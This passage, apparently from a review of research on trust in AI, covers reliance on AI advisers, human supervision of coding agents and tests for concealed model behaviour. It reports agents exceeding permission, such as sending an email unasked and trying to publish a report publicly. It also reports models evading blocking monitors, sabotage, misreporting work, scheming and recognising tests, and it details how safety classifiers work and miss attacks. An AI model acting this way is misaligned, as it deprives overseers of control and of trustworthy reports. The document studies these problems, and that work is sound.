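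That conclusion calls for some caution because the comparison put the always-right AI at a disadvantage. Most of the claims in first disagreements were true, but only half of those in the last conversation were. In a like-for-like comparison, a good record did raise reliance on the AI, from 74% to 90%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and another version of it gave a weaker result.

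The high starting point may also come more from the assistant's arguments than from trust. In part of the third experiment, people saw only one line from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. At the first disagreement, about 30% of them adopted that answer, compared with 59% to 74% of those who could discuss it. If people simply trusted any answer a language model gave, far more of those who saw only the one line should have adopted it.

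Across the 3,563 conversations in the four experiments, people were more likely to give way to an AI adviser that opened with flattery. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause. People who said they knew a lot about the subject were no harder to persuade than others, but those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

### Aversion and preference

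Earlier experiments seem to disagree about whether people trust machines too little or too much. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is better than the alternative. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

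In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviews experiments from economics. He argues that people rely on AI selectively, depending on what they know about it and on the rules and incentives they face, and that aversion to AI and preference for it are not opposing traits. He therefore asks whether people's reliance is calibrated, meaning that they neither reject a useful system despite credible evidence that it performs well (under-reliance) nor follow a system despite evidence that it is unreliable (over-reliance).

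This account fits the fourth experiment well because both patterns appear in it. Before seeing an adviser's record, people deferred to the AI more often than to a human, which looks like preference. After two errors in four, reliance on the AI fell sharply, while reliance on humans with the same record barely changed, which looks like aversion. But aversion in the 2015 sense means rejecting an algorithm that is still the better option. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. People were therefore right to rely on the AI less, and even 55% reliance may have been too high.

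Irlenbusch's definitions also separate two groups that look alike in the table. Students who followed an adviser that was never right, after seeing it fail four times, were over-relying. Students who followed it without feedback had little evidence to judge it by, so their mistake came more from a lack of information than from poor reasoning, and better information would help them.

Irlenbusch adds that low use of AI is not always a mistake, because a person may want a human to make a decision for reasons of dignity or control, however accurate the machine is. He also limits his review to experiments that meet the standards of economics, such as paying participants according to their choices and not deceiving them. The experiments by Jones and colleagues met neither standard. Students earned nothing for a correct answer, so some may have agreed with the adviser because arguing took more effort.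 People with something to lose might learn faster.

### Slow learning, and beliefs carried between tasks

People do not quickly learn how reliable an AI is just because they are paid to do well and shown every correct answer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults worked with what appeared to be one AI system on three tasks of ten rounds each. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on trip planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. They earned a bonus for good performance.

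Biswas and colleagues wanted to know how far each result should have moved a person's estimate. This depends on how firmly the person holds it, so before each task they asked what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. From the two replies they worked out how many past answers the person's current estimate was worth. Suppose someone puts the AI's accuracy at 60% and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on nine earlier answers. One more correct answer should then raise the estimate to 64%:

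(0.60 × 9 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.64

On average, participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own predictions implied they should. In the example, they would move to 62%. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because errors in estimating how firmly people hold their views would also make them appear to move too little. But the result was similar under looser and stricter rules about which replies to include. This limited movement may help explain why so many students still followed the adviser after four visible errors. The analysis combines successes and errors, so it cannot show whether errors affect people more strongly than successes do, as research on aversion suggests.

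Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task 10 points more confident in the AI than another person began the next task 3 to 4 points more confident. The AI's actual score on the earlier task did not help predict this starting confidence once the person's own impression was taken into account. Initial estimates were also about 8 points higher for each extra point of general trust in automation, measured on a five-point scale.

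The researchers treat any carry-over as irrational because the three tasks were unrelated, but that seems too strict. A person who believes that some AI systems are better overall than others has reason to take success on one task as mild evidence that a system will do well on another. In this experiment, though, that inference was wrong, and anyone who went from the picture task to the grammar task would have started out expecting too much. People can easily make the same mistake with today's chatbots, which offer many different skills through one conversation window. They would be trusting the system as a whole, whereas Lee and See recommend trusting particular functions.

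### Whether explanations help

An explanation could give people some of the evidence they would otherwise get from feedback. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants were high-school graduates who could follow the subject but mostly could not solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from an AI model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

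The experiment had five groups of 25 participants. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the working that some models write out before they answer, and the third saw a summary of that working. The fourth saw an explanation, written afterwards, of why the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. The researchers define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person accepted.

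| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation improves their judgement. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than that group and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy equalled that of people who saw both sides (60.4%). Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and by less than 4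 points. Only the two-sided explanation lowered it noticeably, by 7 points, but chance could easily produce a drop of that size in groups this small.

The ratings of helpfulness are more worrying, because people judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% of them correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful. People seem to have taken a confusing trace as a warning and been less careful when the trace was clear. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other kind of explanation, although it helped their accuracy less than the trace did.

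A larger experiment cited by Palod and colleagues gives some support to their concern. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were provided or when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

The advisers' arguments in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were also explanations. They made false claims more persuasive, but they also gave people something to test. On the last question of the third experiment, where the adviser was always wrong, 42% of people gave in after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint with no argument. In conversations without feedback, however, people were much more likely to accept a true claim than a false one, which was not the case with hints alone.

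Which effect is stronger seems to depend on people's prior knowledge. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which an adviser with a good record was no more likely than one with a bad record to be arguing for the truth. An AI adviser did about 17 percentage points better when it argued for the truth among people who were 90% confident in their original answer, but only about 1 point better among people who were 50% confident. Explanations are therefore least useful as a check for the people who most need advice. These findings concern explanations given before anything has gone wrong.

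### An assistant that adjusts to its user's trust

If the same explanation helps one person and misleads another, an assistant could vary what it shows. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) built one that does this according to how much its user trusts it. People with degrees answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

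Both high and low trust in the AI were associated with errors by doctors. When doctors had reached a different diagnosis from the AI, they switched to its wrong diagnoses 26% of the time when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected its correct diagnoses 68% of the time when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher. The researchers did not assign people to high or low trust, so these results do not prove that trust caused the errors.

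Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant designed to adapt to the user's trust. When trust was low, it gave reasons in favour of its answer, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. They report that this reduced inappropriate reliance, meaning both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, by up to 38%, and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. These are the best results across several settings, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each group, so a typical benefit would be smaller. Making people pause before deciding reduced their acceptance of wrong advice but did not stop them from rejecting right advice. The approach also worked with a real language model in place of the simulated assistant.

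The main practical obstacle is that the assistant needs a measure of its user's trust. In the experiments, people reported their trust after every problem, which few would tolerate at work. The researchers tried to infer trust from how people used the assistant, but their estimates were not accurate enough to identify when trust was very high or very low.

The method also ignores how good the assistant is. High trust is a problem only if the system does not deserve it, and an excellent assistant that argued against itself whenever people trusted it could make their decisions worse. A company selling a bad product could also benefit from using only the first half of the method, which gives doubtful users more reassurance.

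### Long use without answers

Biswas and colleagues showed people the correct answer after every decision, as did Srinivasan and Thomason, but this rarely happens outside experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may arrive months later, and that a failed job application has many possible causes besides the advice. Some questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend never get an answer. The experiments also gave either authoritative feedback or none, whereas people in ordinary life pick up hints from sources they only partly trust.

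Even the experiments without feedback used questions with known answers. The researchers needed those answers to create an adviser that was always wrong and to tell good reliance from bad. If nobody knows the answers, a researcher can count how often people follow the advice but cannot tell whether they follow it too often, however long the experiment runs.

Conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and all five took place in one sitting. The researchers measured people's beliefs immediately afterwards, so they do not know whether the effect lasted until the next day. Someone who uses a chatbot for a year has more opportunities to notice it contradicting itself or to compare its advice with a colleague's. They also have more time to form a habit, or to form an impression of the chatbot on easy tasks and apply it to hard ones.

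Real assistants also fail differently from the advisers in these experiments. Few are wrong every time, and feedback quickly exposes those that are. An assistant that is wrong in 1% of its answers would get through five conversations without an error 95% of the time. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how people would come to recognise a system that is nearly always right, or one that misleads them only on a few subjects.

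People can sometimes judge an adviser without being told the answers. In Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people guessed the dates of historical events with help from advisers, and learned which advisers were good even without feedback. A guess that is centuries out shows an adviser's ignorance much more clearly than a choice between two options does. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people, also without feedback, came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement is a useful guide if the person is usually right, because a good adviser will then agree with them more often than a bad one.

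Jones and colleagues ruled out this second route by choosing questions so that each person's own answers were wrong half the time, but it remains possible in everyday use. A person who is often wrong would learn to favour an adviser who shares their mistakes, and a system that tends to agree with its users could gain everyone's trust without being accurate. Agreement may be the main evidence people get when they don't learn the correct answer, so its effect could grow over months of use, but the longest of these experiments included only 30 decisions.

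## How people supervise AI agents in everyday use

A programmer using a coding agent can make 30 decisions about its work in a morning, and the company that runs the agent records them. These records come from people doing their own work over weeks or months. They show what people allowed and what they stopped, but seldom whether those decisions were right.

Anthropic has published several sets of figures about its coding agent, Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but users could turn on auto-approve, which lets it act without asking at each step. They could also interrupt it while it worked.

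### Approving less, interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops).

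Auto-approve use and interruptions can rise together. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad command at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt the agent. With auto-approve on, there is no prompt to refuse, and the user has to interrupt instead. As more people switch to auto-approve, interruptions should go up even if nobody becomes more watchful.

Greater use of auto-approve probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. As a rough calculation, suppose people interrupt at a fixed rate in each setting, and turns divide between the settings as sessions do. For the average rate to rise from 5% to 9% while auto-approve goes from 20% to 40% of sessions, people would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others. A gap that wide seems unlikely, because people interrupt for many reasons unrelated to permission. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000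 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them the user was supplying technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also have set harder tasks, which need more input, or learned when to step in.

Anthropic suggests that the rise in auto-approve reflects "a steady accumulation of trust", and another of its findings gives this some support. The longest uninterrupted turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026, before shortening somewhat. They grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, so users' habits probably changed as well as the models. But approval prompts are the default for new users, so some of the rise in auto-approve may come from people who preferred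 it from the start and took a while to switch it on.

Experienced users may also differ from newer ones in more than experience. Anthropic published the study in mid-February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day since September. Most users do not run that many, and those who do may have favoured auto-approve from the start. Tracking the same people from their first session to their 750th would show whether they used auto-approve more as they gained experience.

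Even if people really do change their habits, they may not trust agents more, since they may switch off permission prompts because they find them tiresome. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight, and it advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action. Users' interruptions are some evidence that they are watching, but not that they interrupt at the right moments. A destructive command can finish before anyone has read it. Watching also seems to replace careful approval more than supplement it. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval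 requests less closely. Only 20% of developers in that study logged or audited what their agents did, so most would struggle to find out later what they had missed.

Less supervision could still be appropriate if the agents had improved. Inside Anthropic, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. In data from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude also made these classifications, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. If the pattern is real, people supervise agents less closely on complex tasks, where the work is harder to check.

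### What a 97% approval rate can show

In an August 2026 post, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. Anthropic infers that many people click through prompts by reflex. This is known as approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve too many actions stop paying attention to what they are approving.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's automated check, which now does this job for many users, approved 99.6% of 10,000 routine actions in a test on Anthropic employees' traffic, a larger share than people approve.

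The comparison with plans is more informative, since the same people using the same product do push back on plans, but the two decisions differ. A plan describes an approach in ordinary language, most programmers have opinions about approaches, and rejecting a plan may only mean requesting changes before work begins. A permission prompt covers a single step, often without enough information to judge it.

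*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, and the user would have to open the file to see that code. The reports include only cases that somebody thought worth reporting, so they do not show how often approvals go wrong.

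People's settings are better evidence that permission prompts are a burden. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. Half of the command-line version's active users had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and Anthropic considers many of those rules about as permissive as allowing every command.

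### The planted commands

To measure how many dangerous commands people miss, researchers need to know how many appeared. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what the testers believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check.

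| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the check caught 89%. Using both would have caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of them, so those commands were probably harder for people too.

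The testers had nothing of their own to lose. They could reasonably have assumed that a research company's test environment was disposable and got on with the coding. Developers whose own files are at risk may check more carefully, but those who see these prompts all day have had more time to form the habit of accepting them. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands people catch at work, and it is hard to know whether it is too high or too low.

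The comparison with the check has other problems. Anthropic built the check to block dangerous commands and also designed the experiment, and the commands it planted may resemble the ones its check handles well. It also reports how often the testers refused dangerous commands but not how often they refused safe ones, which matters because anyone can catch more by refusing more. Still, the difference is very large. Having something at stake would have to make people more than six times as likely to catch a dangerous command before they matched the check. I would not expect caution alone to do that, but an experiment on developers' own projects could settle it.<br>

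Testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may partly reflect differences between testers, because those who click quickly reach a fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. Fatigue cannot be the main reason people missed so many commands, because they missed about five in six even early in a session.

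Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

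The people here had something to lose, but they chose their own group, and those who chose the automated check may have had different projects or been more careful in other ways. The percentages also depend on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. If the systems flagged sessions with the automated check three times as often, those sessions would contain more serious harm overall, despite the lower percentage.

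### An email sent without asking

People may be better at approving actions when there are few of them and each one clearly matters. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech delegate five tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students asked it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they rated the agent on several five-point scales.

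OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students raised this as a concern. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 on average for the email, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. Their trust averaged 3.10 for the email, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused for a person to review it.

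Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, which is regret over something an agent did without authorisation, even if it did it well. They argue that the students objected because an email reaches someone else and cannot be taken back. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student still decided what to do with it.

Students may have trusted the agent less with the email partly because the email was not very good. They rated the agent's success on it at 3.70 out of 5, compared with 4.30 or more on every other task. The study also did not vary the order of the tasks or whether the agent offered previews. Email quality is a less likely explanation for the objection to the missing preview, because even students who liked the email objected.

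The students wanted more approval steps, while many Claude Code users took steps to have fewer. These preferences are compatible if people want to approve an email to a professor but not every command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly recommends letting low-risk actions go ahead automatically and requiring approval for risky ones. It also recommends checkpoints that let people undo an agent's actions, so that they don't have to catch every mistake beforehand. The students said they wanted a preview, but nobody tested whether they would read it carefully or keep reading it after many emails.

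### Trusting the check instead

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which automated checks replace the user's approval. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps.

One part of Claude Code's auto mode scans what the agent reads, such as web pages, for hidden instructions that might hijack it. Another part, the classifier, judges what the agent is about to do. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in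 a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt. A tired user who wanted the report uploaded might easily have approved it.

The user still depends on AI they cannot fully check, which now includes the classifier as well as the agent. In the version that Anthropic first described, the classifier was also a Claude model, so the two may share some blind spots, as Claude's reviewers might have done in the Bun project. Users can read the classifier's rules and add their own, but they cannot easily predict how it will apply them.

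Users also learn little about how well the classifier works from using it. If it misses a dangerous action, the action goes ahead, and the user may never connect it with any later damage. If the agent seldom attempts anything dangerous, sessions will be similarly uneventful whether the classifier is good or poor. The experiments on advisers showed that people adjust their reliance poorly without this kind of feedback. With manual approval, users could at least see each command, even if they did not look.

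Anthropic also decided for users how to balance unnecessary blocks against missed dangerous actions. The classifier uses a fast filter to mark anything that might be dangerous, then a slower stage to reason about whatever was marked. In Anthropic's early tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of routine actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower stage cut unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A user guarding a hospital's records might prefer the filter alone, while someone building a game at the weekend would probably prefer both stages.

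The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions by agents at Anthropic, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Employees had refused these actions or somebody had flagged them afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

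Outside companies have tested later versions, though at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of them, and Apollo then tried others Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is the more useful result, because it suggests that Anthropic taught the classifier more than how to recognise particular examples.

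A second company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with hidden instructions. None of its 720 attempts worked against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks worked against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so the test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds.

### Who reads the code

Auto mode does not send file edits inside the user's project to the classifier, so it would have let the agents in the Bun project write their empty stand-in functions. Its purpose is to stop destructive actions, not poor or misleading work. Catching such work is usually the job of whoever reviews the pull request, a change that a person or an agent proposes to a shared codebase.

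The best independent data on how people supervise AI agents come from GitHub, a website where developers share code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the recorded reviews of 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents. They also compared some of these pull requests with ones by people in the same projects.

| Author of the pull request | Number | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | A person took part |
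|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| AI agent, projects with both kinds of author | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Person, the same projects | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

In projects that received both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing almost equal shares of each. The low overall figure in the top row therefore has more to do with which projects the agents contributed to than with who wrote the code, and it does not show that developers accept AI-written code without review. The figure also excludes cases where a maintainer reads a change carefully and merges it without leaving a comment.

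People who took part in reviews behaved differently when the pull request came from an agent. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a fault, compared with 2% on pull requests by people. They were also less likely to be the only reviewers of agents' pull requests. Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes, or measure whether the reviews caught any mistakes. An instruction to an agent may follow close reading or may pass on an error from an automated test.

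*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The reviewers could be taking extra care, or the code could need more fixing. Developers say in surveys that they trust AI-written changes less, but an experiment suggests that this may not affect what they accept. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, so knowing that an AI wrote the code may do little to protect a reviewer who cannot follow it.

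### Checkpoints outside programming

Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it, test it and compare versions before release. A research summary can't be tested this way, so somebody has to read the sources to check it.

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool for systematic literature reviews, which gather and assess the research on a question. Users must approve the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report. Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers, tried the tool for about 15 minutes, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two (35%) answered 4 or 5, another 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2.

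Islam and colleagues take this to mean that about a third of users would accept the output unchecked. That goes beyond what the question asked, and the researchers did not observe whether these people would check a report they needed for their own research. They also did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so we cannot tell whether a rating of 4 was too high. But 15 minutes is very little time to find out whether a literature review has missed or misread a paper, so the high ratings probably reflect how the output looked more than any evidence that it was right.

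A user can pass each of the tool's checkpoints with a single confirmation, much as a programmer approves a permission prompt. Islam and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, requiring more effort where mistakes matter most, for instance by making users open a cited source before they accept a claim based on it. Unlike another confirmation button, this would put the evidence in front of the user, but requiring it for every claim could become as tiresome as the prompts that programmers switch off.

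## Technical tests for concealed behaviour

A user who suspects that an AI system is concealing something can do little more than ask it. Specialists can put it in thousands of staged situations, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, examine its internal activity, or train it to admit misconduct. These specialists work for the companies that build the models, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or independent firms such as Apollo Research. A clean result should raise trust only if a model that was concealing something would have been less likely to produce it than an honest model.

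### Behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, researchers put a model in a situation where it would benefit from concealment and record what it does. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes several of Apollo's scenarios. In one, a model privately fills in a survey that will decide what powers it gets in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to an "AI Safety Review Board", which will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The researchers check whether the copy matches the original. Another scenario sets an impossible programming task to see whether the model claims to have finished it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research.

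Apollo and OpenAI used such scenarios in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend, and deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. According to the summary on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, the training made covert behaviour significantly rarer but did not eliminate it. The models also became better at recognising the tests, so it is unclear whether they became more honest or only learned what testers want to see. The scenarios were deliberately unusual, so they do not show how often models scheme in ordinary use.

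More recent results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares the company's new flagship model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
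| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with default rules about asking first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Most of these tests measure rule-breaking, whether or not the model hides it, but two others measure honesty more directly. Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have run checks it had not. It also failed ten times as often to mention that its search tool was unavailable.

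OpenAI wrote the tests about blocked actions and warnings after Astra's training ended, so Astra cannot have learned the answers. But the company warns that a rate of zero does not show that Astra would respect every restriction in other settings. Like the company's checks, tests of this kind can also miss rare misbehaviour.

### When a model recognises the test

A clean test result is weaker evidence when the model can tell it is being tested (evaluation awareness), as in the company example, because a model that behaves well only when watched can also pass. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works with sensitive data, infers that nobody is likely to keep logs, and then misbehaves.

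Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which was which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

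These scores measure what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, but that assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on the choice of examples. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a different mix of real conversations could change which model seems most aware.

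Models also mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked this during part of the training of OpenAI's model o3, at a stage meant to improve its abilities and before any safety training. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on tests of this kind. The model also reasoned more about graders, rewards and monitoring in general, and sometimes searched its surroundings for a grading program. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that thinking about how it will be graded helps a model score well in many kinds of training. If so, developers may produce evaluation awareness without meaning to.

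A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its response. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six openly available models. In all six, internal activity differed between test questions and real conversations, yet at least 93.9% of each model's written responses showed no sign of awareness. Models were also not reliably more likely to mention a test on the questions where their internal activity looked most test-like. Some of the internal difference may arise because benchmark questions are written in a different style from ordinary chats. But artificially strengthening the internal pattern could make models write more about being tested, so the pattern is probably related to recognising a test.

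Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that behaviour changes little when a model's output states that it is being tested. Both could be right if stated awareness is a poor guide to actual awareness. During o3's training, stated awareness rose tenfold, while misbehaviour in a group of the tests fluctuated and ended close to where it began.

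Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has real consequences, so bad results need interpreting too. In a 2026 post about its own audits, Anthropic asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. The company chose its main examples from runs in which the model did not mention a test, but it does not treat this as conclusive.

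In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because, according to Heidari and colleagues, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo considered its tests unreliable. Apollo also had little time. A forum post by Ivanov quotes Anthropic's report on the model as saying that Apollo received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before the assessment's listed date of 5 February.

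In May, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. In July it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. The trade outlet Forkast reported that Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests or written about them less often. Because Apollo's finding is only a comparison, it should reassure users about Sol only as far as they already had reason to trust the models it was compared with.

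### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written working, often called its chain of thought, can reveal a motive that the action alone does not. When given the impossible programming task, a version of o3 wrote in its chain of thought about whether hidden tests would catch a workaround. Someone who saw only the finished code might have taken the workaround for an honest mistake.

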